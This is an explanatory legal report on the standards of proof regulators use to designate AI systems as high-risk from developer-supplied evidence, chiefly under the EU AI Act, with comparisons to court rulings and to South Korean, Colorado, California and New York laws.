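# Evidentiary standards for designating AI systems as high-risk from developer-supplied evidence

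## What a high-risk designation is and what has to be proved

A high-risk designation is a legal decision or rule that places an AI system or model in a category with stricter duties. The fullest example is the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The European Commission's overview, *AI Act*, distinguishes four levels of risk: a short list of banned practices, a high-risk tier with heavy duties, a tier with light duties, and a bottom tier with almost none, which includes most software.

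Regulators usually designate an AI system as high-risk before it has hurt anyone, so they impose burdens to prevent harm that may never happen. Most of their evidence comes from the system's developer (the "provider" in the AI Act), because the developer ran the tests and keeps the records. People who agree that some AI systems need stricter rules still disagree about how much proof a regulator should need, who should have to supply it, and how far to trust the developer's evidence.

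### What changes when a system gets the label

The European Commission's page *Employment* gives an automated tool for matching and ranking job candidates as an example of a high-risk system, because hiring software may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination. It is also hard to find out why such software ranked one person above another, so a rejected applicant may never learn that the ranking was unfair.

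Without the high-risk label, the developer could sell this hiring tool like any other business software, subject to the general law on discrimination and data protection. With the label, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers*, a law firm's summary, the developer must run a continuous process for finding and reducing risks, use relevant and representative training and test data, write technical documentation, and make sure that the tool logs its own operation and that the logs are kept for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 16* adds that, before the first sale, the developer must complete a conformity assessment (a formal check against the Act's requirements), sign a declaration, affix the CE mark, and enter the tool in a register. Under a later point of the same *Article 16*, the developer must also demonstrate that the tool complies if a national authority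 makes a reasoned request. The developer therefore bears the burden of proof once the tool is labelled high-risk, but it is harder to say who has to prove what before then.

None of this applies to hiring tools yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of 2026, moved the starting date to 2 December 2027. One reason was that the technical standards developers were supposed to follow came late, as the European Parliament's researchers explained in *AI Act* (2025, since updated). A tool already on the market by the new starting date generally falls under the duties only if its design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

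A large general-purpose model that answers questions, writes software and carries out tasks for many people may also help an intruder break into computer networks. The matching label in the AI Act is "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". Every developer of a general-purpose model already has to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine those that don't. The systemic-risk label adds duties to test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice gives the details. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer following the Code must decide who oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance, and must describe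 the arrangement in a written safety framework.

The two systems pose different problems for a regulator. The hiring tool has one use and a familiar kind of harm, which falls in small amounts on many people, most of whom cannot see it. The general-purpose model has many uses, and whether it does harm depends on what malicious users do with it. That harm could be rare and very large.

### Burden, standard, admissibility and weight

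Lawyers split the question "is there enough proof?" into four parts, and arguments about AI regulation often go wrong by running them together.

The *burden of proof* determines which side loses if the evidence is not good enough. If nobody can tell whether the hiring tool marks down older applicants, the tool is labelled high-risk when the developer has the burden, but not when the regulator does.

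The *standard of proof* is how convinced the decision-maker must be before treating a claim as established. The regulator might need only a decent reason to suspect that the hiring tool marks down older applicants, or it might need to be almost certain.

*Admissibility* is whether the decision-maker may consider a piece of evidence at all. A strict rule might exclude a leaked internal test of the hiring tool, even if the results were revealing.

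*Weight* is how much an admitted piece of evidence should change the decision-maker's view. The regulator might admit the developer's fairness test of the hiring tool but give more weight to a university's test of the same tool.

A regulator can be lenient on one of the four and strict on another. For instance, it might admit everything the developer sends, give most of it little weight, and require only a low standard of proof.

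### The ladder of standards

Five standards of proof recur in legal writing. The right-hand column below applies each to the claim that the hiring tool marks down older applicants. The examples are only illustrative, since no court has set these thresholds for AI.

| Standard | Roughly what it demands | What might be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Reason to suspect | A concrete ground, more than a hunch, for a claim that may well turn out false | Several rejected applicants over 55 report the same odd result |
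| Substantial evidence | Enough for a reasonable person to accept the claim, even if another reasonable person would not | One competent test finds a gap between age groups, and another finds none |
| More likely than not | The claim is more probable than its denial | Most of the good evidence points to a gap |
| Clear and convincing | The claim is highly probable and the remaining doubts are small | Several sound tests agree, and the developer's rival explanation looks weak |
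| Beyond reasonable doubt | No doubt remains that a sensible person would take seriously | Repeated tests agree and no other explanation survives |

No single legal system uses the whole ladder in this form. British anti-terrorism law after 2001 used the bottom rung by letting the Home Secretary certify a foreigner whom he "reasonably suspected" to be a terrorist, as the House of Lords recounted in *Secretary of State for the Home Department v AF (No 3)*. "Substantial evidence" belongs mainly to American administrative law, where a court uses it to review what an agency has already found. American judges recognise the top three rungs and call "more likely than not" the preponderance of the evidence. Ordinary English law has only two of those three, "more likely than not" and the criminal standard. Lord Hoffmann, one of the judges in the *Rehman* case below, dismissed talk of a "high" civil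 standard as a mixed metaphor, because the civil standard always means more likely than not.

Courts rarely attach numbers to standards of proof. "More likely than not" is the exception, since it can only mean above 50%. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court described its three standards entirely in words. It conceded that nobody had compared how juries apply all three and guessed that people understand the middle one least well. The Court still thought the choice of standard mattered because it divides the risk of a mistake between the two sides and shows the decision-maker how serious the decision is.

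The same standard of proof can also require very different amounts of evidence. Lord Hoffmann gave the example of an animal walking in Regent's Park, in London. It takes more evidence to persuade someone that the animal was probably a lioness than that it was probably an Alsatian. Similarly, it takes little evidence to establish that a general-purpose AI model can write a convincing scam email, but a great deal to establish that a small, cheap model can shut down a power grid unaided.

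### Why a prediction is different from a past fact

Ordinary proof concerns events that either happened or did not. Lord Hoffmann, in a passage the UK Supreme Court quoted in *U3 v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2025), compared the law to a binary system of zeros and ones. If a judge thinks it 51% likely that a driver ran a red light, the judge treats the driver as having run it. If the evidence leaves the judge undecided, the party who bears the burden of proof has failed to prove the point.

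A test result fits this scheme. Suppose a developer's engineers had a general-purpose model attack twenty practice networks, and it broke into fourteen. A regulator can check the logs and find that result proved or not proved under any standard of proof. The claim that someone will use the model to shut down a hospital in the next two years is a prediction, so there are no logs to check. Whether it comes true also depends on factors other than the model, such as who gets access, how well the safeguards hold, and whether hospitals update their software. The most anyone can offer today is a probability.

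The hiring tool raises a milder form of the same difficulty. A regulator can prove that the tool ranked older applicants lower in a trial on past applications, but can only predict whether it will do so next year, for employers with different vacancies and applicants. This prediction is safer, though, because the tool will be doing much the same job.

Probabilities can justify action well below the 50% line. The judges in *U3* borrowed an example from an earlier judge, Lord Browne-Wilkinson. In 1940 the people responsible for air-raid warnings receive five unconfirmed sightings of what may be enemy bombers. They cannot say of any one sighting that it was probably a bomber. They should sound the siren anyway, because their task is to judge whether there is a risk of a raid. Some arithmetic makes the point sharper. If each sighting has an independent one-in-ten chance of being real, the chance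 that at least one is real is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41,$$

which falls short of "more likely than not" and is plainly enough for a siren. (At one in five each, the total rises to about 67%, so Lord Browne-Wilkinson was a little quick to say that unproven sightings could not logically add up to a finding.) The sum works only if the sightings are independent. Five reports that all go back to one nervous observer are worth about as much as one report, and the same is true of five reassuring documents that all rest on one developer's test.

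The probability of harm is different from the decision-maker's confidence in the estimate of that probability. For example, a law could require the regulator to show that it is more likely than not that a model has at least a one-in-twenty chance of contributing to a serious attack. The regulator would then have to prove a risk to an ordinary standard of proof, and could do so without showing that an attack is likely.

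### Two ways courts have handled predicted danger

In *Addington*, Texas sought to commit Frank Addington to a mental hospital indefinitely for what he might do, after he was arrested for threatening his mother. He accepted the state's facts and admitted that he was ill, but he disputed two psychiatrists' prediction that he was probably dangerous to himself or others. The Texas Supreme Court considered "more likely than not" a high enough standard, while Addington argued for "beyond reasonable doubt".

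The U.S. Supreme Court chose the standard between them, requiring at least clear and convincing evidence. "More likely than not" would split the risk of error evenly between Addington and the state, which the Court thought unfair because he stood to lose much more. The criminal standard works in criminal trials because it applies to "specific, knowable facts", but a finding of dangerousness depends on how experts interpret the facts, and the Court doubted that a state could ever prove dangerousness beyond reasonable doubt. Four years later, in *Jones v. United States* (1983), the Court let the government hold a person whom a criminal court had acquitted on grounds of insanity, with the insanity proved only by a preponderance of the evidence. The criminal court had already found beyond reasonable doubt that the person had committed a criminal act, and the justices took that act as a sign of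 future danger.

The British judges took a different approach. Shafiq Ur Rehman, a Pakistani minister of religion, had worked in Oldham since 1993. In 1998 the Home Secretary decided that he should leave the country because of his links to a group the Home Secretary regarded as terrorist. Rehman appealed to a special tribunal, which asked whether the government had proved its case to a "high civil balance of probabilities". The tribunal considered each allegation separately (recruiting, fund-raising, sponsoring trainees, and building up a group of trained men who had returned to Britain), found none of them proved, and allowed his appeal.

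In *Secretary of State for the Home Department v. Rehman* (2001), the House of Lords held that the tribunal had asked the wrong question and sent the case back, but the judges gave different reasons. Lord Slynn said that if the government relies on specific past acts, fairness requires it to prove them to the civil standard, but a "real possibility" of future harm is then enough. Lord Hoffmann thought the concept of a standard of proof was "not particularly helpful" when the question is the extent of a future risk. In his view, the decision-maker should look at all the evidence together and consider how probable the harm is, how serious it would be, and how the decision would affect the person subject to it.

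Lord Hoffmann's approach has since prevailed. *U3* concerned a woman who lost her British citizenship after living in territory held by the Islamic State group. The Supreme Court accepted that a significant possibility, even one below 50%, may reasonably justify removing citizenship if the danger is grave enough. But the evidence as a whole must still give the decision a rational basis, and the decision cannot be upheld if there is no real possibility that a crucial allegation is true.

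Suppose the best estimate is a 30% chance that criminals will use the general-purpose model in a serious attack. Under a rule like the one in *Addington*, a regulator would need clear and convincing evidence that the model is dangerous, so the outcome would depend on whether the law counts a 30% chance as "dangerous". Under Lord Hoffmann's approach, the regulator could weigh the 30% chance directly against the size of the harm and the burden on the developer.

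Neither case applies directly to AI. Addington faced confinement and Rehman expulsion, while a developer faces paperwork, delay and expense, so its claim to special protection is weaker. The British judges also deferred to the Home Secretary because he had the advice of the security services and answered to Parliament, which may not be true of an AI regulator. In both cases the state had gathered the evidence against a person who resisted it, whereas an AI regulator often depends for its evidence on the company it may designate.

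### The evidence a regulator may hold

Whichever approach a law follows, the regulator has to start from things that exist now. It may hold any of these:

- The developer's description of purpose, meaning what the company claims the system is for. It can decide the matter: under the European Commission's text of *Article 6*, a developer who thinks that its system escapes the high-risk category despite being on the Act's list must write down why before selling it.
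- Evaluations, which are structured tests of what a system can do or tends to do. They depend on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, and a half-hearted test makes a model look safer than it is.
- A safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use.
- Outside tests by people whom the developer neither controls nor can silence, such as researchers who send the hiring tool pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's age.
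- Incident reports, which record what has already gone wrong in use.
- Complaints from people who believe that the system has harmed them, though a rejected applicant seldom knows how the software ranked anyone.
- Disclosures by whistleblowers, who may have seen results that the company kept to itself, or only a corner of the picture.

Before release, much of the evidence on this list is unavailable. Nobody has used the product, so there are few incidents or complaints. Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if the developer gives them access, and employees may have strong reasons to keep quiet. That leaves the description of purpose, the evaluations and the safety case, all of which the developer writes.

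## What proof current AI laws ask for

The European Union's AI Act has no single standard of proof for classifying a system as high-risk. It describes the required proof in at least six phrases, each for a different decision, and defines none of them. The wording in the table comes from the European Commission's online text of Articles 6, 52, 80, 90 and 93.

| Phrase | Article | Who must meet it | What follows |
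|---|---|---|---|
| "reason to suspect" | 90(1) | The scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise the Commission | The panel may send a formal alert to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement arm for AI |
| "sufficient reason to consider" | 80(1) | A national market surveillance authority, which polices products on sale | The authority must evaluate a listed system that its developer classed as not high-risk |
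| "sufficiently substantiated arguments" | 52(2) | The developer of a general-purpose model with high-impact capabilities | The model escapes the systemic-risk label |
| "objective, detailed and new reasons" | 52(5) | The developer of a model that the Commission has designated | The Commission may reconsider |
| "concrete and reliable evidence" | 6(6) and 6(7) | The Commission | It may widen the exception to the high-risk list, or must narrow it |
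| "serious and substantiated concern" | 93(1)(b) | The Commission, after evaluating a model | It may request the developer to reduce the risk |

Only "reason to suspect" clearly corresponds to a standard of proof. It is the lowest one, and meeting it only allows the panel to raise an alarm. Some of the other phrases are hardly standards of proof. "Concrete and reliable" describes the quality of a piece of evidence, so it bears on admissibility and weight. A regulator could have a concrete and reliable study and still be undecided. "New" in Article 52(5) also works as a rule of admissibility, because a developer cannot reopen a designation with reasons that existed when the Commission made it. Small differences in the English wording also settle little, because the Act's versions in all 24 official languages have equal authority.

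None of the six phrases applies to the designation itself. An authority needs "sufficient reason" to start examining the hiring tool, but Article 80 then refers only to what the authority "finds". EU courts would probably borrow a standard from other fields of law. In *CK Telecoms* (2023), a merger case, the Court of Justice held that the Commission need only show that its forecast of a merger's effect on competition is more likely right than wrong, overturning a lower court that had required a strong probability. Merger control is a fair comparison because there too the Commission acts on a prediction and draws much of its evidence from the companies' own papers. If judges applied that standard to AI, the Commission would have to show that a model more likely than not *presents a systemic risk*, which is much easier than showing that it will more likely than not cause a disaster.

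### The hiring tool

Classifying the hiring tool starts with Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses in eight areas, including education, policing and employment. The employment entry covers software that filters job applications and evaluates candidates. A tool that does this is on the list whether or not anyone can show that it discriminates. Legislators predicted the harm for the whole category, so only the tool's function has to be proved in each case.

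Under the exception in Article 6(3), a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence decisions. The exception applies if any one of four conditions holds. The examples below adapt some of those in the Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs at its front.

- The system's purpose is a narrow procedural task, such as spotting duplicate applications.
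- Its purpose is to improve the result of something a person has already done, such as polishing the language of a recruiter's letter.
- Its purpose is to detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it. A program might flag that a recruiter has marked this month's applicants more harshly than last month's.
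- Its purpose is a preparatory task, such as translating applications before a recruiter reads them.

All four conditions depend on what the developer intends the system to do, so a developer could satisfy one without running any tests. But a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and whether it profiles people depends on what it actually does. EU data protection law defines profiling as automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict performance at work. A tool that ranks candidates by expected fit does this, so it stays high-risk however its developer describes it. The developer could sell the translation feature alone and claim the exception for that.

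A developer who claims the exception must register the system in an EU database and give its written assessment to a national authority on request. The Digital Omnibus (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) removed two items from the database entry, including a short summary of the developer's grounds for considering the system not high-risk. The entry will still show which of the four conditions the developer relies on, but the reasoning will be kept in the developer's file. Legislators justified the change on grounds of cost and pointed out that authorities can still request the file. Rejected job applicants and journalists have no such right, though they may be the first to notice that a "preparatory" tool is deciding who gets an interview.

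If a market surveillance authority finds sufficient reason to doubt the classification, Article 80 requires it to evaluate the system against the conditions in Article 6(3) and the Commission's guidelines. If it finds the system high-risk, it orders the developer to comply within a set period, and the developer faces fines if it misses the deadline. A separate fine applies if the authority establishes that the developer misclassified the system in order to avoid the rules. A developer that makes an honest mistake and corrects it in time therefore faces no fine under Article 80. To prove that a misclassification was deliberate, the authority has to establish the developer's motive, mostly from documents the developer wrote, such as a sales brochure that contradicts the file.

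The wording also varies with the regulator. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office alone supervises most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model, so it would supervise a hiring tool from a large model company instead of a national authority doing so. The AI Office may open a formal investigation on "reasonable grounds to suspect" a breach. A national authority that wants the AI Office to act must have "well-founded and sufficient reasons to suspect" one under Article 75, but under Article 75a it may send a request if it only "has reason to suspect" one. Because one amending law uses three new phrases for neighbouring steps, it seems unlikely that the legislators had a scale of proof in mind.

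The AI Office may also use its powers before it opens an investigation, on its own initiative or after a complaint. It can therefore ask for documents first and find the reasonable grounds it needs in the answers, so the formal threshold restrains it less than the wording suggests.

A separate test determines whether AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, toys and lifts, is high-risk. It applies from 2 August 2028, while the rules for the listed uses apply from 2 December 2027. The AI must be a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the product must need a third-party conformity assessment. The Omnibus narrowed the first condition by excluding AI that serves only comfort, efficiency or similar ends. However, AI whose failure would endanger health and safety still counts as a safety component, even if the developer describes it as a convenience. Engineers can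 investigate whether a failure would be dangerous without relying on the developer's description.

### How a new use joins the list

Because being on the list has so many consequences, the proof needed to change the list matters more than the proof needed in any one case. Under *Article 7*, the Commission may add a use only if the systems belong to one of the eight existing areas and their risk is equivalent to, or greater than, that of systems already on the list. A use outside the eight areas would need new legislation, however strong the evidence.

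The Commission has to consider the systems' intended purpose, how widely people use them or are likely to, what data they process, and how far they act without human control. It has to consider how many people a harm could reach, whether those people can opt out, whether they are in a weak position relative to whoever uses the system, and how easily someone could reverse the outcome. It must also take into account the systems' benefits and the remedies that other EU laws already offer.

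Past harm is only one of these criteria. The Commission must consider whether the use has already harmed people or raised significant concerns, and reports or documented allegations to national authorities can show this. Complaints to those authorities about a new kind of workplace software would therefore count as evidence even if no court had upheld them. The Commission could also add a use that had not yet harmed anyone if its risk were high enough compared with the uses already listed as high-risk.

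This comparison is weak because the Act doesn't measure the risk of the uses already on the list. "Equivalent" therefore has no fixed value, and an official could defend very different answers depending on whether they compared a new use with the least or the most risky one listed. The remaining check is political, since the European Parliament or the Council can block an addition within three months, extendable by another three. In its 2026 review, the European Commission acknowledged that guidelines for interpreting some concepts and uses on the list were still pending.

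The Commission may widen the exception if it has "concrete and reliable evidence" that some listed systems pose no significant risk. It must narrow the exception by deleting a condition if it has such evidence that the deletion is necessary to maintain the level of protection. No change may lower the overall level of protection.

### The Commission's draft reading of the rules

The European Commission had until 2 February 2026 to issue guidelines on classification, and published a draft on 19 May. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) discuss intended purpose at length because classification depends heavily on it.

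The Act defines intended purpose as the use the developer intends, as specified in its instructions, sales materials, statements and technical documentation. The Commission's reading is that an authority should consider all of these together. Suppose a company sells a text-analysis program and forbids recruitment uses in its terms of service, but demonstrates the program to customers by ranking job applicants. The disclaimer would not keep the program from being classed as high-risk, because the company's overall presentation promotes the forbidden use.

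Under the draft, if a developer's materials present a system as broadly applicable and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would treat the system's purpose as including those uses, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. A general office assistant may therefore be high-risk even if its developer never mentions hiring.

A decent legal objection to the draft is that it comes close to merging two things the Act separates, intended purpose and "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It does this by counting foreseeable uses that the developer failed to rule out. The Commission could answer that leaving a use unmentioned in a brochure is also a choice, and that without such a rule any developer could avoid the high-risk list by staying vague. That answer is persuasive for a company whose marketing invites every use, but less so for a small firm that never thought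 about recruitment.

The draft's approach gives regulators a useful cross-check. Developers gain by making their systems look less capable to regulators and more capable to customers, so the documents they write for each audience err in opposite directions.

The draft guidelines' chapter on the Annex III list interprets the Article 6(3) exception narrowly, as EU courts usually do with exceptions. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. National authorities are still likely to follow them, according to *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high-risk AI systems*, a note by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026), from the compliance software vendor Secure Privacy, advises any developer who departs from the guidelines to keep a file explaining why. The Commission extended its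 consultation to 23 July and promised a final version by the end of 2026, but developers have only the draft to plan with until it adopts one.

### The general-purpose model

The systemic-risk label depends mainly on what a model can do. Under the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model carries the label if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Testing could establish this, but Article 51 also contains a presumption. The law treats a model as having such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary sums that computers perform. For a sense of scale, a developer with 10,000 chips, each sustaining 10^15 operations a second, gets there in

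$$\frac{10^{25}}{10^{4}\times 10^{15}} = 10^{6}\ \text{seconds},$$

or just under twelve days. The developer can work out the figure from its own records, so there is little to argue about at this stage.

The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. According to recital 112, reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, companies book computing power long before they use it, so they generally know early that they will cross the threshold. The notice may therefore be due before the model is finished.

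When it notifies the Commission, the developer may argue under Article 52 that its model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, presents no systemic risk. The developer bears the burden of proof, so if the Commission remains undecided, it rejects the arguments and the systemic-risk label stays. Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's answer and does not suspend the label in the meantime.

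Rebuttal is difficult because a developer must submit its arguments with the notification. A developer that notifies early must argue about a model that nobody can yet test in its final form, while one that waits until the model crosses the threshold has two weeks to make its case.

The presumption concerns a model's capabilities, but the rebuttal concerns its risk, so it is not obvious whether good safeguards could defeat the presumption. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) suggest that the rebuttal must also rest on capabilities. According to Technology's Legal Edge's summary, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a developer must show from the model's capabilities that it presents no systemic risk. A developer that argued it guards a powerful model well would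 probably fail, because safeguards do not change what the model can do. Its best evidence is then a set of low test scores, which the Commission has to judge without knowing how hard the testers tried.

A model trained with fewer than 10^25 operations can get the label too. The Commission may designate it on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, using the criteria in Annex XIII. These include the model's size, training data, input and output types, benchmark results, and reach. The Act presumes high reach once 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. Some of these criteria concern the market rather than danger, so a popular model of middling ability could qualify if the Commission judged its impact equivalent to that of the strongest models.

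Starting six months after the Commission designates a model, the developer may request a reassessment and must give reasons that have arisen since the decision. The Commission must consider the request but need not reopen the case. If it reassesses the model and keeps the designation, the developer must wait another six months before asking again. Article 52 offers this route only for models the Commission designated by decision. The text provides no equivalent for a developer whose model crossed the computing threshold and whose arguments failed.

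*Article 91* lets the European Commission request the developer's documentation and any further information it needs to assess compliance. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office may test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access through the developer's interface or even to source code. It may test for compliance only where the documents were insufficient, and it may test to investigate systemic risks only in models that already have the label. For an unlabelled model, the regulator must therefore first show that the developer's documents are insufficient before testing it.

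If the tests raise a "serious and substantiated concern", the Commission may ask the developer to reduce the risk. Oddly, Article 93 sets that threshold only for this milder measure. A request to restrict, withdraw or recall a model needs only to be "necessary and appropriate". Read literally, the article lets the Commission request a model's withdrawal on weaker evidence than it needs to request a safeguard. EU law's general requirement that measures be proportionate should prevent this, but a court would have to set the missing standard.

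### Enforcement so far

The high-risk rules do not yet apply, so evidence-gathering under the classification rules has so far concerned general-purpose models. The Commission issued its first formal information requests on 29 August 2026, less than four weeks after its power to fine model developers took effect. A request implies little about the company, because Article 91 does not require any suspicion of a violation. The Commission may send one simply to find out whether a developer complies.

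The scientific panel can send the Commission alerts that may lead to a designation, but it cannot demand documents itself. If it needs a developer's records, it must make a "duly substantiated request" to the Commission, which decides whether to ask the developer for them. An alert must state the relevant facts and the panel's reasons, and under Article 90 it may include information the panel gathered on its own initiative. This is one of the few points in the procedure where independent evidence can trigger a designation before the developer has supplied anything.

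The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) lets companies that build products on someone else's model report suspected breaches of Articles 53 to 55, which set out model developers' duties. These companies often know a model's faults better than officials do. But the channel doesn't cover Articles 51 and 52, on classification, so a company that thinks a model should be classified as posing systemic risk has no obvious way to complain that it hasn't been.

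### Penalties for false or misleading evidence

A regulator that relies on information from developers needs a way to punish false or misleading information. If a company gives a national authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, Article 99 allows a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, the cap is the lower figure. Under Article 101, developers of general-purpose models that intentionally or negligently mislead the Commission face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher. A developer's lawyers may answer on its behalf, but the developer remains responsible for what they send.

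The Omnibus added more detailed rules for systems that the AI Office supervises. The office may send a company a simple request for information. The company may ignore it, but any answer must be correct and not misleading. The office may instead issue a formal decision ordering the company to answer, and then fine it up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day it refuses. If the office closes a case because a company has promised to change its conduct, it may reopen the case when it finds that the company's information was wrong or incomplete.

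These penalties apply to replies to an authority's request, but a developer who claims the Article 6(3) exception writes its assessment before anyone has asked for it. A false assessment can therefore go unseen for years. The developer can be fined for supplying misleading information only once an authority requests the assessment, and for deliberate misclassification only if the authority establishes the motive.

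The other limit is that a developer can report a weak test accurately. A developer who spends two days trying to get dangerous behaviour out of a model, fails, and reports exactly that has supplied correct information. An authority might call the report misleading if it left out how little effort went into the test. The threat of a fine may therefore make developers more careful to disclose their methods, but it gives them no reason to test more thoroughly.

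### South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also combines a list with a judgement about risk. It defines "high-impact" AI as a system used in a listed area, such as hiring, that may significantly affect or endanger life, physical safety or basic rights. As in the EU, the company must first review whether its system qualifies, but it can then ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm the answer.

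Under the EU's draft guidelines, by contrast, a developer that is unsure can ask a service desk or a national authority, but it remains responsible for its own assessment. Official confirmation from the ministry gives a company certainty before it sells anything and puts a public body's judgement on record. However, the ministry still decides largely on what the applicant chooses to send, and a company confident of a favourable answer has more reason to apply than one that would prefer not to find out.

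Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, as passed in 2024, defined a high-risk system by its role in decisions instead of listing products. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision about matters such as employment, lending or housing. An output could be a substantial factor if it assisted in the decision and was capable of altering the outcome, so a regulator would not have to show that it had ever changed one. In any enforcement case, a developer that had met the bill's documentation and disclosure duties would be presumed to have taken reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. Colorado's lawmakers postponed the start to 30 June 2026 and continued to debate a rewrite, so the 2024 text is more useful as an example of how to design such a law than as a guide to a company's present duties in the state.

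## The case for designating by listed use or size, without proof of harm

Supporters of designation by rule want it to be enough for a regulator to show that a hiring tool ranks job applicants, which a sales demonstration can prove. Proving that the tool will mark down older applicants next year would require data on real applicants, an expert to analyse them, and an answer to the developer's own expert.

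Supporters of designating by listed use or size agree that harm is the reason for the label. They argue that legislators should predict that harm once for a whole class of systems, because legislators can hold hearings and commission impact studies, and they answer to voters if they get it wrong. Officials then only have to check a system's current use or size, so nobody has to argue about whether a 30% chance of a serious attack makes a model "dangerous" in law.

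A precise rule costs more to write and less to apply. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow analysed this trade-off in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). In a simplified version, if drafting the precise rule costs $F$ more than drafting a vague one, and each decision under it costs $c$ less, the precise rule is cheaper overall once the number of decisions exceeds

$$n^{*} = \frac{F}{c}.$$

If the rule cost an extra €10 million to draft and saved €200,000 on each decision (both figures are invented), it would pay for itself after 50 decisions. Employers can choose among far more than 50 hiring tools, so the saving there is large. But comparatively few companies build the largest general-purpose models, and a regulator could afford to investigate each of them, so cost alone is a weak reason for a computing threshold.

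A better reason is that the developer controls most of the other evidence. Superficial testing can make a model look safe, but it cannot change the number of operations used to train it.

Case-by-case proof is also slow. EU competition law relies on it to police powerful companies, and EU legislators concluded that enforcement came only after the event and required long investigations of very complex facts. So in 2022 they passed the Digital Markets Act, which uses numerical thresholds to identify "gatekeepers", the large platforms through which businesses reach their customers.

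### How a threshold does the work of proof

A threshold can serve as a presumption or as a definition. The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations of training compute is a presumption, which the developer may try to rebut. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, instead defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning. A developer cannot get its model exempted by showing that it is harmless, and the state cannot use SB 53 against a dangerous model trained with less compute.

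Under SB 53, any company that trains a frontier model has some duties, including reporting serious incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates, must publish a full safety framework. The law uses revenue only to identify which companies can afford the paperwork, not as evidence of danger. New York's legislature first based its RAISE Act on compute spending, then amended it to follow California's formula. The act takes effect in January 2027.

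| Law | What the regulator checks | Can the company argue its way out? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, listed uses | Whether the system does a listed job, such as ranking applicants | Yes, under the exception, unless the system profiles people |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | More than 10^25 training operations | Yes, with its notification |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 training operations, and revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | No |
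| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same two figures, after the amendments | No |
| EU Digital Markets Act | Market value or turnover, number of users, and three years at that size | Yes, with its notification |
| EU Digital Services Act | At least 45 million monthly users in the EU | No, though it can dispute the count |

Officials can check a compute figure worked out from chips, speed and running time against a second estimate, based on the model's size and the amount of text it learned from:

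$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{tokens}.$$

Training a model takes about six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word fragment in the training data). About two of these (a multiplication and an addition) are for processing the token, and about four are for calculating how to adjust the parameter. Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, the same figure Meta published.

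The formula leaves out compute spent on later stages of training and on generating artificial training data. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models accept estimates within 30% of the true figure. With that margin, the choice of method could decide whether a model at 1.1 times the threshold gets the label, though it hardly matters for a model at four times the threshold.

### What it takes to rebut a presumption: *Bytedance*

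No EU court has yet interpreted the AI Act's rebuttal clause. The closest guide is the General Court of the European Union's *Judgment of the General Court* (2024) in *Bytedance v Commission*, which concerned the Digital Markets Act. Under that act, a company is a gatekeeper if it has a significant impact on the EU market, runs a service that is an important gateway between businesses and customers, and holds an entrenched position. None of the three requirements is numerical, so the act presumes each of them from figures:

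- **Impact:** a market value of at least €75 billion, or EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of three years, with the same service running in at least three member states.
- **Gateway:** at least 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users a year in the EU.
- **Entrenched position:** user numbers at that level for three years running.

A company that meets the thresholds may present, with its notification, "sufficiently substantiated arguments to demonstrate that, exceptionally," it is not a gatekeeper. Article 52 of the AI Act uses the same words for a model that crosses the compute threshold.

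ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, notified the Commission on 3 July 2023, and the Commission designated it a gatekeeper on 5 September, about nine weeks later. TikTok had 125 million users in the EU in 2022. In court, ByteDance did not dispute that it met the thresholds, and the case was entirely about its rebuttal.

ByteDance argued that raising doubts should be enough to make the Commission open a market investigation, a longer inquiry into whether the company really is a gatekeeper. The General Court disagreed. It held that the company bore the burden of proof, and that the words "exceptionally" and "manifestly" in the act required its arguments to show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption was in question. The company did not have to disprove the presumption conclusively, and the Commission could not demand excessive or unrealistic steps. The Commission also had to consider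 arguments without figures if they related directly to the thresholds, but it could disregard economic arguments about market definition or efficiency.

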